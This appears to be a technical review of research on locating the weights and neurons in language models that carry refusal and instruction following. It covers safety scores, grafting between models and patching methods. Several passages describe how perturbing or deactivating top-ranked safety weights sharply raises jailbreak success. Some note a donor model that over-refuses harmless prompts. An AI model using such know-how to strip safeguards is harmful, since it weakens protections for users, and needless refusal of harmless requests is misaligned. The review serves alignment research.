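The evidence that early layers matter for safety comes from deactivating safety neurons cumulatively, layer by layer. When deactivation started from the first layer, refusals had almost disappeared after 10 layers in Llama2 and Mistral and after 16 in Llama3-8B. When it started from the last layer, refusals persisted until nearly all the safety neurons were off. The difference may partly reflect the general fragility of early layers, as in the picture-naming study. The published control can't rule that out because it matched only the total number of neurons, not their layers.

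### Expected Safety Impact, step by step

SNIP measures how likely the model is to give particular refusals. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, wanted a score for the safety of whatever answer the model actually gives. They define

S(θ) = average of s(y)

where y is an answer that the model with weights θ generates to a harmful request, and s(y) is the probability that a judge model assigns to the answer being safe. The judge is Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier for unsafe text, and the requests come from AdvBench. The score of a weight, its Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is

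ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|

A judge's score has no usable gradient, since a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every chosen token as it was. Qi and colleagues get around this by replacing each chosen token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary:

ỹ = softmax((l + g)/τ)

Here l is the vector of logits, g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which reproduces the randomness of sampling, and τ is a temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one token, but the mixture still changes smoothly with the logits. The judge may have a different vocabulary, so a matrix M of zeros and ones matches identical tokens, and tokens without a match drop out. The chain rule then gives

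∂s/∂θ ≈ (∂s/∂ỹ) · M · (∂ỹ/∂θ)

They average this over many answers. Replacing the judge with GPTfuzz, a smaller one with a different architecture, changed the attack success rates in the later noise test by less than three points.

The other factor, σ, represents how much the weight is likely to change. Qi and colleagues point out that every first-order score makes an assumption about this. Gradient-mask tuning (GMT) uses the gradient alone, which assumes that all weights change by the same amount, while SNIP also multiplies by the weight, which assumes that large weights change more. Qi and colleagues prefer the standard deviation because weights are distributed differently across modules and layers, and they intend it to approximate how far fine-tuning would move a weight.

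They compute σ from a single saved copy of the model, in which each weight has only one value and therefore no standard deviation. σ presumably describes the spread of a group of weights, such as all those in a matrix, but they don't specify the group. If that reading is correct, σ is the same for every weight in the group, so the order within the group depends entirely on the gradient. The factor would correct for differences of scale between matrices but not between neurons in the same matrix. How widely the weights in a matrix vary also differs from how far training would move them, and the paper has no measurements that connect the two.

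### Six lists under the same noise

To test the score, Qi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the highest-ranked weights and compared five other ways of choosing the same number of weights. They measured attack success on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak, in which the requests are disguised by jailbreak tactics. For Llama3-8B-it, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, with noise in 1% of the weights, the results were:

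| Choice of weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15.3% | 30.5% |
| Random | 15.6% | 31.6% |
| Safety neurons | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| GMT | 32.4% | 43.2% |
| Wanda | 36.8% | 48.0% |
| SNIP | 37.6% | 50.5% |
| ESI | 59.1% | 67.5% |

ESI's effect was also concentrated in its highest-ranked weights. Noise in the top 0.1% raised HarmBench attack success to 42.4%, close to the 47.8% that SNIP reached with 5% of the weights. ESI came first in all eight models tested. The largest, Qwen3-235B, was more robust, with noise in 1% of its weights raising attack success from 9.1% to 33.1%.

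Broken language is unlikely to explain these numbers, because an answer counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it a 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, meaning full compliance with the harmful request. The test requests came from different benchmarks than the ones used to compute the scores. However, Qi and colleagues don't report how large the noise was or how the noisy models did on arithmetic or exam questions, so it is unclear how specific the damage was to safety.

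The test is also partly circular, because ESI estimates how much S will change when the weights are perturbed, and the experiment perturbs the weights and measures a change in safety. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation proportional to σ, then to first order the spread of S depends on the sum of the squared ESI scores. The top of the ESI ranking has the largest such sum of any list of its length, so it would beat the other lists almost by definition. The experiment does show that the gradient estimate is good enough to be useful, and that a local score still predicts damage when the noise is large enough to change answers, on new requests and with a different judge. This is evidence that safety is sensitive to those weights, but it doesn't show that safety training stored refusal in them.

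The formula also fails to predict the direction of the change. Random noise has no average effect to first order, yet attack success rose in all eight models. This consistent increase must involve curvature or other effects that ESI omits.

The results for Qwen2.5-14B-base strengthen the objection. This model has had no explicit safety training, and its HarmBench attack success rate was 55.1% before any noise was added. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights in its ESI ranking raised the rate to 78.5%, while no other list took it above 56.0%. The model may have learned to refuse some requests from its pretraining text, but a method that finds "safety-critical" weights here cannot be locating only what safety training added. Testing whether weights hold what safety training added requires comparing the trained model with its version before that training, for instance by copying weights between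 the two.

The order of the other lists also depends on the intervention. SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight, and safety neurons are defined by deactivation, but the test added noise instead. When Zhao and colleagues deactivated about 0.5% of the neurons in the same Llama 3 model, attack success on HarmBench requests rose from 7% to 96%. Adding noise to twice that share of neurons raised it only from 15.3% to 28.5%. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since keyword matching is more lenient than the GPT-4o grading. The lists probably differed too, because Qi and colleagues set their own cutoffs for safety neurons and gave an example with 1,200 from the MLP and 200 from attention.

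ESI replaces the loss in SNIP with S and the weight's size with σ, and the paper doesn't test the two changes separately. GMT and SNIP differ only in whether they multiply by the weight, and their HarmBench results are about five points apart, while ESI leads SNIP by more than 21 points. This suggests that the judge-based gradient contributes more than σ does, though a direct test would be easy to run.

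### Where the high scores are, and what they are good for

In dense models, which use all their weights on every token, the ESI totals were concentrated in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of the attention blocks. Value matrices determine what information a head carries from one position to another, while the query and key matrices determine where it reads from. Middle-layer MLPs also contained many high-scoring weights. In mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many MLPs (the experts) and sends each token to only a few of them, the high scores shifted to experts in late layers.

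Qi and colleagues summed scores to get the layer totals, which favors parts of the network with many weights. Experts contain most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, which partly explains their large share. Size can't explain the high scores of the value matrices, which are small. But in Llama 3, four heads share each set of values, so each value weight affects all four, which would raise its score for almost any behavior. Computing the same map for an unrelated ability, such as arithmetic, would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety.

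Safety Enhancement Tuning, one of two defensive uses of the scores, uses examples of safe answers to train only the 1% of weights with the highest scores. With one of two training sets, 100 steps of this training reduced the HarmBench attack success rate of the Llama3-8B base model from 41.2% to 7.4%. Training a random 1% of weights reduced it to 34.8%, and training all the weights reduced it to 5.9%. For the other training set, the paper gives 5.2% in one place and 9.1% in another for what appears to be the same experiment.

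Safety Preserving Adaptation instead trains a model for a new task by updating only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores. After this training on math problems, Llama3-8B-it had a HarmBench attack success rate of 15.6%, up from 15.0%. Training a random 10% of weights raised it to 26.1%, with nearly the same math accuracy. This result does not necessarily contradict the freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues, because they froze at most 67% of the weights, while this method freezes 90% and trains only weights that barely affect S to first order. The result supports using ESI to protect a model's safety during ordinary fine-tuning, but provides little evidence about whether the method would stop someone trying to undo that safety.

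### Do the rankings agree?

None of the studies above reports how many weights the ESI list shares with the lists from SNIP, Wanda, GMT or the safety-neuron method, so it is unclear whether ESI found different weights or ranked many of the same ones better. The closest evidence comes from studies that made other comparisons.

Li and colleagues tested whether a single method finds the same weights when it uses different harmful requests. They ran each method on ten datasets and divided the number of weights or neurons in all ten lists by the number in at least one:

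| Method | Overlap across ten datasets | After removing the utility region |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. But the overlap measure is strict. If ten lists of 100 weights share 90 and have 10 unique weights each, any two lists overlap by 0.82, but all ten overlap by only 0.47. The drop in overlap after subtraction is more worrying, because the remaining list is supposed to be specific to safety. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets on more similar topics also gave more similar lists, so part of each "safety region" seems to be specific to one kind of harm rather than to refusal in general.

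*NeST* (2026) reports much more stable results for neurons selected with a probe. The lists of neurons overlapped by 76.8% on average when the probe was trained with different random seeds and by 90.2% for two harmful datasets. Both figures are for pairs of lists, so they aren't directly comparable with the ten-way figures.

Stability is also weak evidence that a list is correct. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of weight matrices by their average activation, and the ranking hardly changed between 8 and 128 text samples. But when they deleted the 30% of rows ranked lowest in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to about 140,000. When they ranked the rows with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path to the actual input, perplexity after deletion was 98. Part of Wanda's stability may be equally uninformative, because one of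 the two factors in its score is the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset.

Eswar and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output score back through the layers, for finding rows that favor compliance with harmful requests. Deleting the rows that either method found made four chat models refuse more. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of requests involving hate or crime rose to between 82% and 95%. Deleting random rows from the same layers, a control they ran for relevance propagation, gave about 27%. Yet the top 1% of rows from the two methods overlapped by only 3% to 6%, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance.

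They call the structure redundant because many different sets of rows can produce the effect. Their experiment adds refusals instead of removing them, so it doesn't show that the weights behind existing refusals are equally redundant. It does show that two lists can have almost nothing in common and both control refusal, in which case neither list identifies a single place where refusal is stored. The locations also differ between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the top rows from relevance propagation were in the MLP matrices that feed the neurons, whereas Zhao and colleagues had assigned almost the same share to attention in Llama 2.

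## Moving refusal from one model to another by copying weights

To find which weights carry the refusals that safety training added, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model, the donor, into a less safe model with the same architecture, the recipient. Then they counted how many harmful requests the resulting hybrid refused. As a weight perturbation, this is

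θ_hybrid = θ_recipient + m ⊙ (θ_donor − θ_recipient)

where m has a 1 for each copied weight and a 0 for every other, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Unlike adding random noise, copying weights changes each copied weight exactly as training did. It tests whether the trained values are enough to produce refusals in a model without that training.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, had proposed the method under the name "grafting". They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and used gradients to search for the best m. Copying 0.01% of the weights recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Copying the weights that had changed most worked much less well, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. When they fine-tuned with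 AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, they found no set this small that worked unless they penalized changes to the weights during training.

### The two pairs and the prompts

The first recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model that reasons at length before answering. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the donor, RealSafe-R1-7B, by fine-tuning this model on 15,000 examples of reasoning that ends in a refusal, so the two models differ only by this training. The training data included no harmless requests, and the donor refuses far too often. It refuses 88.8% of the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which are harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 8.4% for the recipient. The recipient already fully refused 35.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

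The second donor, saferlhf_ultra_sft, is a 32-layer model made by fine-tuning the Instruct (chat) version of Llama 3.1 8B. Zong and colleagues call the recipient "Llama-3.1-8B" and describe it as unaligned. The recipient is almost certainly the pretrained model, because the Instruct version would have complied with too few AdvBench requests to supply the 30 the experiment used. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the Instruct version refused 98% of harmful prompts, and *WalledEval* (2024) rates Llama 3.1 8B as safe on 100% of AdvBench.

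If so, the difference between the Llama models includes all of the chat training. Copying weights may make the hybrid answer as an assistant, and some refusals could follow from that alone. The pretrained Llama already refuses 21% of the harmful prompts in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) reports an average of 48% for three other pretrained models. Copying therefore locates the refusals that training added to those the recipient already had.

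Zong and colleagues used up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks (AdvBench, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest), keeping only prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one. They read every answer and counted explicit refusals on grounds of harm. For the RealSafe pair, they repeated the main tests on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, selected in the same way.

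By construction, the donor scores 30 and the recipient 0, so a hybrid's count divided by 30 is the fraction of the gap it closes. But the models sampled their answers randomly, at a temperature of 0.6, so a recipient that complied during selection might refuse the same prompt on a second try, even with no weights copied. Zong and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

### MLP weights and attention weights

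The first hybrids contained large parts of the donor. The table shows how many harmful requests each one refused, out of 100 in the column for the 100 prompts and out of 30 in the others.

| Weights copied | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | 100 prompts | Llama: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 61 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
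| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five | 8 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights in every comparison. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is mainly in the MLPs. However, the MLPs have about seven times as many weights as the attention blocks in the RealSafe pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair.

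Hybrids that received the MLPs of only four consecutive layers allow a fairer comparison. In the RealSafe pair, four layers of MLPs contain 0.81 billion weights, and all the attention matrices together contain 0.82 billion. The average four-layer MLP block transferred 3.6, 2.4 and 6.7 refusals on the three benchmarks, while attention transferred 5, 2 and 10. Attention therefore did about as well per weight as the MLPs. The comparison is still imperfect because the attention weights came from all 28 layers and could work together. The experiment does show that the MLPs as a whole carry more of the transferable refusal, which is compatible with the high sensitivity that Qi and colleagues found in the value matrices of middle-layer attention.

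A study of activations also links refusal to the MLPs. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 chat models with their base versions. They measured how much each block's output raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words, and subtracted the effect on harmless prompts from the effect on harmful ones. Chat training increased the MLP total in all 18 pairs and the attention total in 12. But probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, and chat training did not systematically improve the probes.

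Copying MLPs also made the model refuse harmless requests. The RealSafe hybrid with all the donor's MLPs refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the hybrid with the donor's attention weights refused none. On the larger set, the counts were 33 and 2 out of 100. Zong and colleagues selected harmless prompts that the donor wrongly refuses, so these counts show how much of the donor's excessive caution transferred with the refusals its developers wanted. They don't estimate how often the hybrids refuse ordinary requests. The Llama hybrid refused no harmless TwinPrompt requests, but only five passed the selection.

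### Layers 8–11

To find the depth at which refusal transfers, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. They then ran a greedy search, repeatedly adding whichever remaining block gave the most refusals until they had copied them all. They did this for each pair on each benchmark, and layers 8–11 were added first in all six searches.

Layers 8–11 won all six searches, but narrowly. In four, they led the next block by one refusal (7 to 6 and 10 to 9 in the RealSafe pair, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 in the Llama pair). The other two searches, both on SGXSTest, were ties, with five RealSafe blocks scoring 3 each and all eight Llama blocks scoring 0. These ties were broken by the number of safe answers that weren't refusals. The same block is unlikely to win six times purely by chance, but searches that share a pair of models are not independent. On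 the 100 prompts, layers 8–11 scored 13, and the next-best block, layers 20–23, scored 11.

Copying whole halves of the network gave less consistent results. In the RealSafe pair, the second half of the layers transferred 44 refusals out of 100, while the first half, which includes layers 8–11, transferred only 24. In the Llama pair, nearly all the transferred refusals came from the first half.

Zong and colleagues also copied the MLPs of single layers within the block, for the RealSafe pair only:

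| MLP layers copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 and 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Layer 8 had the highest score of any single layer on all three benchmarks, and adding layer 9 lowered the score each time. Differences this small may be noise, and another of their experiments shows how large the noise can be. They tested the hybrids on 30 harmless requests from OR-Bench, adding blocks in the order from each of the three RealSafe searches. The final test in each order used the same model, because all seven blocks had been added by then. That model refused 3 requests in two of these tests and 6 in the other.

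Weng and colleagues place the MLPs' contribution much later in the network. In the median chat model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 64% of it, up from 23% before chat training. They measure each block's output as if it went directly to the vocabulary, so they would miss a change in layer 8 that acts by altering what later layers do. The two results could describe different stages of one process, in which training changes weights in the middle of the network and late layers turn the resulting signal into refusal words. Neither study tests this by tracing the effect of copied weights through the later layers.

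### When adding a block lowers the count

The full searches gave these counts as the number of copied blocks grew:

| Search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
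| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| RealSafe, 100 prompts | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 | |

In five of the six searches on 30 prompts, adding a block from the safer model lowered the number of refusals at some point. Zong and colleagues take this as evidence that the blocks interact.

The search would produce some declines even if every block helped. At each step it keeps the highest of several noisy counts, so the recorded count tends to be too high. The last step has only one block left to try, so its count doesn't have this bias. This can easily explain the drops from 18 to 17 and from 64 to 61, and might even explain the drop from 24 to 19.

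The increases are better evidence of interaction. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, the eight blocks produced 3 refusals in total when copied separately and 21 when copied together. Adding the last block, layers 20–23, raised the count from 12 to 21, although that block produced none when copied alone. On SGXSTest, the count fell from 8 to 4 when the same block was added.

An invented example shows why no ranking of single blocks can capture this. Suppose that block A writes a warning signal, a later block B amplifies it, and block C causes a few refusals but also interferes with A's signal. Out of ten harmful prompts, the hybrids refuse:

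| Blocks copied | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 8 |

When copied one at a time, the blocks rank A, C, B. Copying the top two, A and C, produces 2 refusals, fewer than copying A alone. The best pair is A and B, even though B ranked last, and adding C to that pair makes the result worse. A single score per block can't represent these interactions, because B's value depends on whether A is also copied, and C's contribution changes sign depending on which blocks are copied with it.

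A greedy search would find the best pair here, but only because A has some effect without B. If A and B each scored 0 alone, the search would start with C. For seven blocks, it tests 28 of the 127 possible combinations, and Zong and colleagues acknowledge that better ones may exist. They also tried only one way of dividing the layers, so if layers that work together were split between two blocks, each block could appear to have little effect. Copying single heads or neurons, as Sun and colleagues do for instruction following, locates the behavior more precisely but multiplies the number of possible combinations.

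The cause of the interactions is unknown. *SLDR* (2026) reports that strengthening some layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct increased refusal, while strengthening others decreased it. Some copied blocks might therefore reduce refusal by themselves, but then layers 20–23 should not have helped so much on TwinPrompt. The hybrids may also malfunction, since no training run produced these combinations of weights and a donor block may receive inputs unlike any it had during training. Zong and colleagues read the answers by hand, which should keep gibberish from counting as refusal, but a damaged model may also fail to refuse. They did not test the hybrids on unrelated tasks, so damage could account for some of the drops.

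Mixed models can still work well. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) combined models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for four languages with one fine-tuned for safety in English. In one version, layers 8–27 came from the safety model and the rest from the language model. Unsafe answers fell from an average of 53.9% to 31.5%, and general ability remained competitive. This shows that a large middle section can transfer safety, but they did not try transferring only the outer layers for comparison.

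Copying in the opposite direction would test whether the donor needs these blocks. An experimenter would replace the donor's blocks with the recipient's, one at a time, and count the refusals that disappear. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a merged model, where restoring a single layer to its base values lowered the safety scores for most layers, by varying amounts, and raised them slightly for a few. The reverse test would be especially useful for the Llama pair, because when blocks work only together, removing any one of them stops the behavior, which makes them easier to find.

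## Instruction following: copying weights compared with copying activations

Zong and colleagues copied at least one layer's MLP at a time, which is too coarse to identify single heads or neurons. Sun and colleagues scored single heads and neurons, once by copying their weights from a tuned model into its base model and once by copying their activations. The models, prompts and measure of success were the same, so any difference between the two sets of scores must come from copying weights rather than activations.

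The experiments test instruction following rather than refusal. The tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters, avoiding commas, or putting a title in double angle brackets. Most results are for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, with further tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B.

### Measuring an instruction inside the network

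An instruction like "use only capital letters" applies to the whole answer, so the logit of a single token is a poor measure of whether the model is following it. Sun and colleagues use an internal measure instead. They run the tuned model on each prompt with and without the instruction, and average the difference in the residual stream at one token position:

v_ℓ = average of [h_ℓ(with instruction) − h_ℓ(without instruction)]

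This gives one direction per layer. To choose one, they add each direction to the base model's residual stream at its own layer and measure how much of the accuracy gap between the base and tuned models it closes. The best layer, which they call the anchor, was layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B and 27 of 40 in the 13B. With the anchor's direction added, the base models came close to the tuned models' accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, so the direction controls the behavior. But this worked well for only six tasks, and they dropped the rest of the benchmark. Their results therefore apply to instructions that a single direction can represent.

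The score F(M, x) is the similarity between v and the residual stream of model M at the anchor layer on prompt x. The base model's shortfall is

G(x) = F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)

As before, the effect E(c) of copying component c is the fraction of this shortfall that the copy removes, averaged over prompts. For weight patching, they copy all of a neuron's input and output weights, but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads share key and value weights in newer models and copying those would change more than one head. For activation patching, they run both models on the same prompt, instead of one model on two prompts, and copy c's activation from the tuned model into the base model.

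### What each kind of copy transfers

Let f(w, z) be the output of a component with weights w and input z. The difference between the two models' outputs has two parts:

f(w_tuned, z_tuned) − f(w_base, z_base) = [f(w_tuned, z_base) − f(w_base, z_base)] + [f(w_tuned, z_tuned) − f(w_tuned, z_base)]

The left bracket is the effect of the component's own weight changes when it receives the base model's input. The right bracket is the effect of upstream changes from training. Weight patching transfers only the first effect, while activation patching transfers both.

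Suppose a neuron outputs n and a later head multiplies it by h, so F = h·n. In the tuned model, both h and n are 1. In the base model, each is 0 if training changed it and 1 if it didn't. The table shows the fraction of the gap in F between the two models that each copy closes.

| Changed by training | Neuron's weights | Head's weights | Neuron's activation | Head's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
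| Neuron only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Activation patching gives the head full credit in every row, even when training never changed it. Weight patching finds the changed component if there is only one, but if the behavior needs changes to two components, it finds neither. A low weight-patching score is therefore poor evidence that training did not change a component.

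*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to activation patching. A copied activation overwrites whatever earlier layers supplied, so an experimenter can't tell whether the component extracts new information or passes old information along. The objection applies to *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which reports that copying middle-layer activations from Llama 3.2 Instruct into its base model consistently increased the behavior that people prefer. Those activations include the effects of every change training made in earlier layers. The experiment shows the signal is available in the middle of the network, but the weights that produce it could be anywhere before that.

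### Middle-layer heads and shallow neurons

On the capital-letters task, activation patching ranked middle-layer heads and nearby neurons highest, while weight patching favored neurons in shallow layers. The two lists of top components had little overlap. The 8B and 13B models showed the same pattern.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a division of labor in which shallow neurons write a signal that the instruction applies, middle-layer heads gather the signal and pass it on, and late neurons turn it into words. The maps differ because one shows the components that write the signal and the other shows those that pass it on.

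If this account is right, removing a relay from the tuned model should stop the behavior, but copying the relay's weights into the base model should not create it. Copying the weights of a component that writes the signal should create it. On the capital-letters task, removing a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced accuracy, and copying those heads into the base model recovered little of it. Removing the shallow neurons that weight patching ranked highest reduced accuracy even more, and copying them recovered much more. The title task gave similar results in all three Llama models. The capital-letters task also gave similar results in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, but those results did not separate shallow components from late ones.

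These tests measure accuracy on finished answers, so they don't depend on the anchor score, although the rankings do. They also show that the last row of the toy table can't be the whole explanation, because then copying the neurons alone would have no effect. The comparison between heads and neurons is less fair because both restoration tests copy weights, which favors the list that weight patching selected. The tests also restored the same fraction of heads as neurons, up to 5%, but in the 3B model 5% of the neurons have about 106 million weights, while 5% of the heads have about 26 million query and output weights.

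Leaving out the key and value weights also puts the heads at a disadvantage. Those weights make up a quarter of the attention weights in the 3B model and half in Llama 2 13B, where the heads don't share them. Qi and colleagues found especially high safety scores in value matrices, so a study of refusal that copied heads this way could miss important weights.

Within a neuron, the input weights mattered more than the output weights. Rankings based only on the output weights matched the full ranking much less closely, and copying both sets of input weights gave the best recovery. Training therefore seems to have had more effect on when these neurons activate than on what they output.

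The shallow neurons also worked as a group, since removing a fairly small set of them could make the behavior collapse even though no single neuron accounted for it. They were partly specific to one instruction. When Sun and colleagues copied the top 2,000 upstream neurons for one task and tested all six tasks, recovery was usually strongest on the task for which the neurons had been selected. If two formatting instructions share so few components, there is little reason to expect refusal to use the same ones.

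### Tracing back from the heads

If the heads pass on what the neurons write, a search upstream from the heads should lead to the neurons. For a head t, Sun and colleagues compute g, the gradient of the anchor score with respect to the head's input h_t. Moving the input along g raises the score fastest. They then score each earlier neuron c by

s(t, c) = Σₚ Δθₚ · ∂⟨h_t, g⟩/∂θₚ

and divide by G(x). The sum runs over the neuron's weights, Δθₚ is the amount by which training changed weight p, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. A high score means that the changes to the neuron push the head's input in the direction that raises the anchor score.

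They traced 200 neurons from each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, and compared them with the top neurons from weight patching. Averaged over the six tasks, the overlaps were:

| Model | Best head | Mean of best 5 heads | Mean of all 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

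The 3B model has 229,376 neurons, so two random lists of 200 would overlap by about 0.1%. Lists of 5,000 neurons gave almost the same averages as lists of 200, even though two random lists of that size would overlap by about 2%. The results varied by task. In the 3B model, the mean over all 20 heads was 0.51 for capital letters and 0.25 for avoiding commas.

Some of this overlap follows from the algebra, because both scores multiply the same weight changes by a gradient of the same anchor score. The direct score counts every route from the neuron to the anchor, while tracing starts from one head's input. Even so, a neuron whose weights changed a lot could rank high on both lists whichever head the search started from. Tracing from random heads in the same layers would show how much overlap to expect for this reason, but Sun and colleagues report no such control. The large differences between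 heads suggest that the overlap is not automatic. The tracing supports their account, but less strongly than a comparison with chance would suggest.

### How accurate the gradient estimates are

To avoid testing every component separately, Sun and colleagues also use the first-order estimate of weight patching, with the gradient taken at the base model's weights and the result divided by G(x). They compared the 20 highest-ranked heads and 1,000 highest-ranked neurons from the two methods, using three consumer graphics cards:

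| Model | Heads in both lists | Time for heads, exact and estimated | Neurons in both lists | Time for neurons, exact and estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 6 minutes, 4 seconds | 80% | 25 hours, 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 18 minutes, 5 seconds | 53% | 5.6 days, 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 52 minutes, 16 seconds | 49% | 20 days, 28 seconds |

For neurons in the two larger models, the estimate is tens of thousands of times faster than the exact calculation, but about half of its top neurons are not in the exact list. The neuron figures are also less certain than they look, because an appendix describes that comparison as being between the top ten MLP layers rather than neurons.

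Exact patching of neurons took so long that Sun and colleagues ran it only on a limited set of cases, so the maps behind the main finding, which show shallow neurons, rest mainly on the gradient estimate. Their definition of a source requires a large effect under exact patching, but they did not test most of the neurons on the maps individually in this way. The restoration experiments confirm that the neurons work as a set, but not that each one belongs in it.

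Attribution patching, the equivalent shortcut for activations, has known failures that help explain such errors. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) described two of them, saturation and cancellation, and proposed a corrected method, AtP\*.

Saturation occurs where a function is nearly flat. With everything else fixed, a head's attention to one position is a sigmoid of a matching score. If the score is 8, attention is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. Suppose a patch lowers the score by 10. Attention falls by 0.88, but the gradient gives an estimated fall of 0.003, so the component looks irrelevant. The correction recomputes attention exactly with the patched value and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

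Cancellation occurs when a component affects the output directly and also has an opposite effect through later components. With a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, the total is 1. If the indirect effect is estimated as 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. They then average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer.

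With the corrections, the estimate ranked fewer important components too low in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. In one example with the largest model, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing attention. The correction for cancellation helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts.

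They also proposed checking for missed components by patching random sets of components from outside the top of the ranking, then comparing the average effect of sets with and without each component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any missed component. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, which is doubtful for the shallow neurons in the instruction-following study because they fail as a group.

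The weight estimate includes neither correction. Gradients for query weights pass through the same attention function, so saturation can make the estimate miss a head too. The estimate also assigns little effect to MLP neurons that were firmly off in the base model and that training switched on, because the activation function is nearly flat there. A search for the source of a trained behavior should find these neurons, and exact patching would measure their full effect.

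Attribution patching may closely match activation patching in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods' results was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. For one kind of change to the input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the exact effect was negative.

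### Whether the shallow neurons are the source

Components after the anchor layer can't change the anchor score, so the search for sources covers only about the first 61% to 68% of the layers. For the remaining layers, Sun and colleagues measured how closely the next-token probabilities matched the tuned model's. They found that removing certain neurons in these later layers destroyed the behavior, and copying those neurons' weights into the base model recovered much of it.

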